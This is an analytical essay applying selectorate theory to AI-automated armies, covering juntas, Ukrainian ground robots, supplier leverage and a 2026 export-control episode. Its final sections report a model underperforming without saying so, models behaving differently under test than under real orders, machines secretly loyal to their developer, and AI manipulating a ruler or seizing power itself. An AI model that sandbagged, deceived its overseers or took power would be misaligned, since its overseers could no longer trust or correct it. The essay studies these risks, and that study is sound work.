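If everyone knows the date after which supporters will be unnecessary, the ruler must match the challenger's full offer in the last round before it, because neither can promise anything for later. One round earlier, he needs to spend only about 1.7 percent, because his supporters will stay to collect the large final payment.

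The ruler could avoid that payment by switching on the machines one round early. His supporters can see this, so they have little reason to believe any date he announces and should demand more money from the start. Secrecy would help him. Forethought describes a head of state who abuses the procurement system to build a personal guard, and a company that designs and manufactures weapons without human workers who might expose the plan.

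Supporters who discovered such a plan might attempt a coup instead of asking for money. In Sudduth's model, officers tolerate a purge only if they expect at least as good a chance of a successful coup later. If machines were about to make every future coup impossible, officers would gain nothing by waiting, and those with any real chance of success would have reason to act at once. The period just before full automation could therefore be the most dangerous of the ruler's career.

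### Machines in a group of three

These calculations begin with a ruler who already controls the machines. In a junta, the members have to decide who will control them. The earlier three-man junta, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, was stable because no member outweighed the other two combined.

New machines leave the group intact if they strengthen every member by the same proportion. Doubling the three powers to 6, 8 and 10 changes neither the balance of power nor the division of income. Giving each member the same number of machines also keeps the group stable, but it makes the shares more equal, so A would favour this and C would oppose it.

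If one member gets all the machines, he can rule alone once his power exceeds that of the others combined. C needs just over 2 units of extra power, B just over 4 and A just over 6. A delivery of 3 units would make C the sole ruler if it went to him, but would leave the group in place if it went to A or B.

Replacing soldiers with robots shifts the balance of power faster than adding robots does. If robots that obey C replace some of A's troops, C gains every unit of power that A loses, so C needs to take just over one unit, about a twelfth of the group's total. Modernising only a small part of the army could therefore end the junta if every new robot obeyed the same man.

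The members' original strengths would matter less as machines came to make up most of the army. If the three acquired 100 units of machines between them, C would need just over 51 to be stronger than the other two combined, and A would need just over 53. The weakest general could become sole ruler almost as easily as the strongest if he ran the office that assigned control of the machines.

Forethought recommends that in democracies no individual should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests dividing command among many officers, or requiring several people to approve important orders. The junta model gives a similar rule, that nobody should hold more than half the power, but that limit may be too high in practice, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

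Machines could also make a surprise attack easier. A general who plans to arrest a colleague has to tell some of his soldiers, and one of them may warn the victim. He would avoid that risk by using robots that obey only him.

Loyal machines would be stabilising in one way. Octavian won over Lepidus's legions, but nobody could win over machines that took orders from one man alone, so each member could rely on the forces he had. However, a rival who hacked the machines would gain an army as Octavian did, perhaps in minutes. The developer might also have made them secretly loyal to someone else, another danger discussed in the Forethought report. A general could then believe he held 8 units of power when he held none.

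### When production needs few workers

Even a ruler with no supporters may pay for public goods that raise his tax revenue. In the earlier example based on Olson's rule, a government with 10,000 taxpayers bought about 156 units. That calculation does not depend on the ruler's need for supporters, so automating the army and police would not change it.

Automating the economy would reduce the ruler's spending on public goods. Under the same formula, the quantity that is best for him depends on the square of the number of workers. If machines replaced nine workers in ten, he would buy about 1.6 units instead of 156. If they replaced 99 in 100, he would buy almost none. The machines' output could make him far richer without giving him any reason to spend more on the people they had replaced.

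The fall would be smaller for public goods that machines also use. Robots and data centres need roads, electricity and protection from attack, so a selfish ruler would keep paying for those. Because machines do not need clinics or primary schools, a government could maintain excellent infrastructure while neglecting public health. A government that taxed human workers, by contrast, would lose revenue if they were too ill to work.

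A ruler would also have less reason to tolerate the freedoms that make human workers more productive. Gartzke's exception for knowledge work would weaken if AI did that work, as the Forethought report assumes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil, and Forethought makes much the same comparison. The data on resource income support it only modestly, because higher oil income was associated with a very small fall in public goods. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, who can demand something in return. The data include no government that needed neither workers nor enforcers, so they may understate the effect of needing neither.

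| Who the ruler needs | Why a selfish ruler would still provide public goods |
|---|---|
| Supporters and workers | Supporters value them, and they raise tax revenue |
| Workers only | They raise tax revenue |
| Supporters only | Supporters value them, but a handful will mostly want private goods |
| Neither | Only for defence or to keep the machines running |

### What the ruler does with the rest

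Selectorate theory predicts the least that a ruler must give away to stay in power. He decides what to do with the remaining money, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave to him for "discretionary purposes". They assume that he would rather keep it than give it away.

The assumption that the ruler doesn't want to spend money on his subjects already matters a great deal when he has three supporters, because he controls about $989,000 of the $1 million. If he spent all of that on public goods, every resident would receive benefits worth about 99 by the square-root formula, compared with only 52 for outsiders under the coalition of 500. When he needs nobody, he can spend the whole budget as he likes, and the prediction that he will spend nothing on his subjects is just that assumption restated.

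Relying on supporters may make a ruler less generous to the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat a ruler's unspent money as a measure of his chances of survival, so a ruler who spends it on the public has less left for a crisis. A ruler whom nobody could remove would not need that reserve. He could safely give the money away, but he could also safely starve or kill his subjects.

Von Knebel suggests that elites who no longer needed citizens might still provide basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. Citizens would have some protection as long as their discontent could threaten the government. If machines could put down any revolt, the services would depend on the ruler's goodwill.

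We can learn little from past dictators about how much goodwill to expect from a ruler who needs no one, because they all depended on other people. Leopold II had to satisfy the men who ran the Congo for him, so his record there reflects their demands as well as his own wishes. The people who gained control of automated forces might also differ from ordinary rulers. Von Knebel warns that AI could give the most power to those with the fewest scruples about using it.

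The wishes of the first such ruler could matter for a very long time. A human inner circle changes its views as members age and die, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, preserving that loyalty indefinitely.

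## Whom a ruler with automated forces would still have to satisfy

In 2026, a ruler with a perfectly loyal AI model would still need people to run it and to repair the machines it controlled. Whether these people are essential depends on how long the machines would keep working without them and how long the ruler would take to replace them.

The best evidence on armed ground robots comes from Ukraine, a democracy fighting a foreign army. A dictator who used robots against crowds would lose far fewer to mines and drones. He might therefore need fewer people to keep them running than Ukraine does, but he would need the same kinds of workers.

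### Operators and commanders

Robots already replace some soldiers at the front. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a Ukrainian unit that attacks with ground robots. He told Tucha (*How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, 2026) that destroying a dugout can take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sends two exploding robots instead. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko reported for CNN that two Russian soldiers surrendered to the unit's robots in the summer of 2025, while a pilot steered the robots from miles away.

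According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026), people still operate most ground robots remotely, and the robots' autonomous functions cover narrow tasks such as marking enemy positions. The robots keep soldiers out of danger but do not greatly reduce the number an army needs.

Larger drones need far more people. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake, puts the number at up to 150 to 200 for each older drone, including maintenance and targeting crews. *Apples and Oranges*, an older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives about 260 for each patrol by a Global Hawk, an American spy drone. About 160 of those people analysed images. AI could largely take over that job, but that would still leave about 100 people.

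A single operator is easy to replace. Drake estimates that training takes three to four weeks, and *UGV Operator*, a vacancy notice from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists few requirements beyond being at least 18, attentive and willing to work in a combat zone. Operators, like ordinary soldiers, are therefore essential only if many refuse at once.

Drake expects software to let one operator supervise many drones. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 robots. If each robot had its own operator, 5,000 operators would have to refuse orders before half the force stopped, but if each operator supervised 100 robots, 50 refusals would be enough. With only 100 operators, the ruler could choose them for their loyalty and pay them well, but a plotter would also have far fewer people to win over.

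Ukraine wants to automate most steps but leave a human to decide when a robot moves, fires or explodes, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*. Such a rule protects the public only if people use their judgement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six surveillance and targeting systems in six countries, including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to suggest targets in Gaza. Investigative reports found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male. A ruler would still need people to approve a machine's suggestions, but they would give him little trouble if they approved whatever it suggested.

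A ruler also needs people to act on what surveillance systems find. By 2022, Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition system, had identified 141 people whom police then detained for protesting.

Commanders are harder to replace than operators because one person cannot direct thousands of robots at once. Ukrainian officers say that robots give commanders a shared live picture of the battle and let junior officers act without waiting for approval (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). A dictator might use this picture to bypass his generals. But until software can plan and run a whole operation, he needs people to do it. Of these people, the ones many operators would follow are the most likely to be essential supporters.

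### Maintenance and supply workers

In 2025, a robot armed with a machine gun, operated by the unit NC13, held a position for 45 days without a soldier beside it. Charter 97 (2026) reports that a crew based about four kilometres from the front serviced it every two days. Each service took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. Without the crew, the robot would probably not have lasted a week.

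Robots also wear out or get destroyed. A commander quoted in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) says that robots near Kupiansk once lasted 12 to 15 missions but by August lasted only three or four. *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (Euromaidan Press) reports that Ukrainian forces carried out 14,000 robot missions in May. If every robot lasted three or four missions, 14,000 missions a month would use up about 4,000 robots, compared with about 1,000 at the earlier rate.

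Ukraine's robots come in about 200 models, and units have to modify nearly all of them before use. These modifications require skilled mechanics, who are harder to replace than porters. Robots already do much of the porters' work. According to Bidochko, about 95 percent of one brigade's robot missions moved supplies or evacuated people, and 2 percent involved combat. A manufacturer told UNITED24 Media that a single robot can carry a load that would take up to ten soldiers.

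Mechanics are essential in a long war but may not be in a short crisis. The robots stop at once if their operators refuse an order, but they may keep working for a day or two after mechanics walk out, which could be long enough to clear a square of protesters. A ruler could do without mechanics entirely only if machines built and repaired other machines, and Ukraine had nothing close to that in 2026.

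### People who train and update the models

A ruler can keep using an AI model after its developers leave, but the model may become less useful. Drake cites a 2024 estimate by Justin Bronk and Jack Watling that drones need changes to their software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective against an enemy who adapts. But most protesters have no jammers or drones, so an old model might remain useful to the police for years.

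Repression may also need less advanced AI than war does. According to Sania and colleagues, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, collects data with advanced image recognition but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. The ruler could run such a system without the world's best AI researchers.

Many governments depend on outside developers. Four of the six systems in the study came from private vendors or partnerships with private firms, while the Israeli military and the city of Amsterdam built their own. Amsterdam's officials scrapped their welfare fraud detection system after audits found bias. The study finds that fewer people can veto or restrain centralised systems, such as those in Moscow and Xinjiang.

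Developers become essential when the whole army runs on a model that only they can change. If there are only a few of them, they could demand as much as the scarce engineers in the earlier calculation. A ruler could weaken their position by splitting the work between rival teams.

AI might later train its own successors. Forethought describes a company chief who has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to build the next generation. The chief would no longer have to worry about developers refusing, but would also lose the people most likely to notice that something had gone wrong.

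### Chip, cloud and network suppliers

A ruler also needs things his own country may not produce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Withholding chips can limit how many machines a ruler adds, but it cannot stop the ones he has, because chips already installed keep running for years.

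A company that runs a service can stop it much faster. Ukrainian units usually steer distant ground robots through Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In February 2026, Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Musk to disable the terminals that Russian forces were using. The Kyiv Independent reports that this hurt Russia's battlefield command and its use of drones and ground robots.

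Russia kept fighting after it lost Starlink. In November, its drones defeated an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian robots with no soldiers beside them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Losing Starlink hurt Russia but did not bring down the government, so Musk was not essential in the theory's sense. A ruler whose police robots all used one foreign network during an uprising would be in much greater danger.

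Cloud companies have similar power over an AI model that runs on their computers. A ruler could avoid this risk by keeping a copy of the model in his own data centres, but he would need more engineers at home. He would be replacing a foreign supplier he cannot control with local people whom he can pay and watch, but who could join a coup.

### Foreign governments

A foreign government can also order a supplier to cut off a ruler. The US government used this kind of power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company therefore disabled both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

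Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was minor. An official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

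The episode shows that a government can remove an AI capability from users around the world within hours. But Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers could switch. A foreign ruler would be in serious trouble only if his forces depended on the disabled model and could not quickly use another. The order would not have disabled a copy stored on his own computers.

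An American president can use the same power against other countries, and no foreign government can easily use it against him. Automation could therefore make rulers of countries that import AI more dependent on foreigners and give rulers of countries that supply it more influence abroad.

A foreign government that could disable a ruler's army could have the same power over him as an essential supporter, even though it is outside the selectorate and so cannot strictly belong to the winning coalition. It would probably want military bases or trade concessions rather than a share of the treasury. The ruler could escape this dependence by building his own chips, data centres and satellites, but that would take most countries many years, if they managed it at all.

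### Whether the machines obey

All these groups matter less if the machines might refuse orders. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that unmanned vehicles will be loyal weapons against protesters. The remote-controlled robots of 2026 are loyal in that they have no choice, but machines that made their own decisions might not be.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without saying so, and linked this to the model's ethical doubts. This is very different from a robot refusing to shoot, but it suggests that a model can fail to cooperate without openly disobeying. A ruler might find that harder to handle than a mutiny, because he would not know which machines to replace.

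Better training may remove such gaps, especially once developers know how to measure them. Developers can train models to obey the law or to obey a ruler, so it matters a great deal who chooses the goal. Tests cannot fully reproduce a real order to fire on a crowd, and a model might behave differently when it receives one. In 2026, a cautious ruler would have little reason to bet his survival on a model's obedience, but he might have more in later years.

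Disobedience by automated units differs from disobedience by soldiers when the units run copies of the same model. Suppose a ruler has ten units, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing an order. Human units might decide independently, although in practice one refusal often encourages others. Units running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse.

| How the ten units decide | At least one refuses | At least half refuse | All refuse |
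|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 65% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| Five follow one model and five another | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| All follow the same model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a single mutinous unit could bring down a ruler, as CAPSAT may have done in Madagascar, the ruler is safest when one AI model runs the whole force. A ruler who could survive losing a few units but not half of them is safer with human soldiers. Buying military AI from several providers, as Forethought recommends governments do, makes it more likely in this example that some of the force will refuse an illegal order, but less likely that all of it will.

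### An AI that controls the ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could endanger dictators even if it did everything they asked at first. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an undated interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he points out that subordinates have usually been the biggest threat to autocrats. Some overthrew their rulers and others turned them into puppets. An autocrat who gives AI too much authority might become its puppet.

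Harari thinks dictatorships are much more vulnerable to manipulation by AI than democracies are. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate only one person. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, considers authoritarian states just as vulnerable as others, because any government that builds AI into its basic work may lose control of it.

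A weakness of Harari's historical comparison is that ambitious generals wanted power for themselves, and an AI might not. But it could still pursue goals that its developers never intended. Forethought warns that someone might use such a system to stage a coup, and that the system might later take power itself.

Egorov and Sonin's model of advisers helps explain why a ruler would find this hard to prevent. If wages and punishment had no effect on an AI, both terms in the formula would be zero, and the ruler could not deter it from lying. A rival's reward might have no effect on it either, so its honesty would depend entirely on its training.

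A ruler could compare advice from several AI systems built by different developers. This would help only if the systems did not share the same faults, and he would still need to know which to believe when they disagreed. Human supporters who have their own sources of information can warn him that an AI is misleading him or that he is no longer in charge. If he replaces the last of them with machines, he removes the people who could overthrow him but also loses their warnings.
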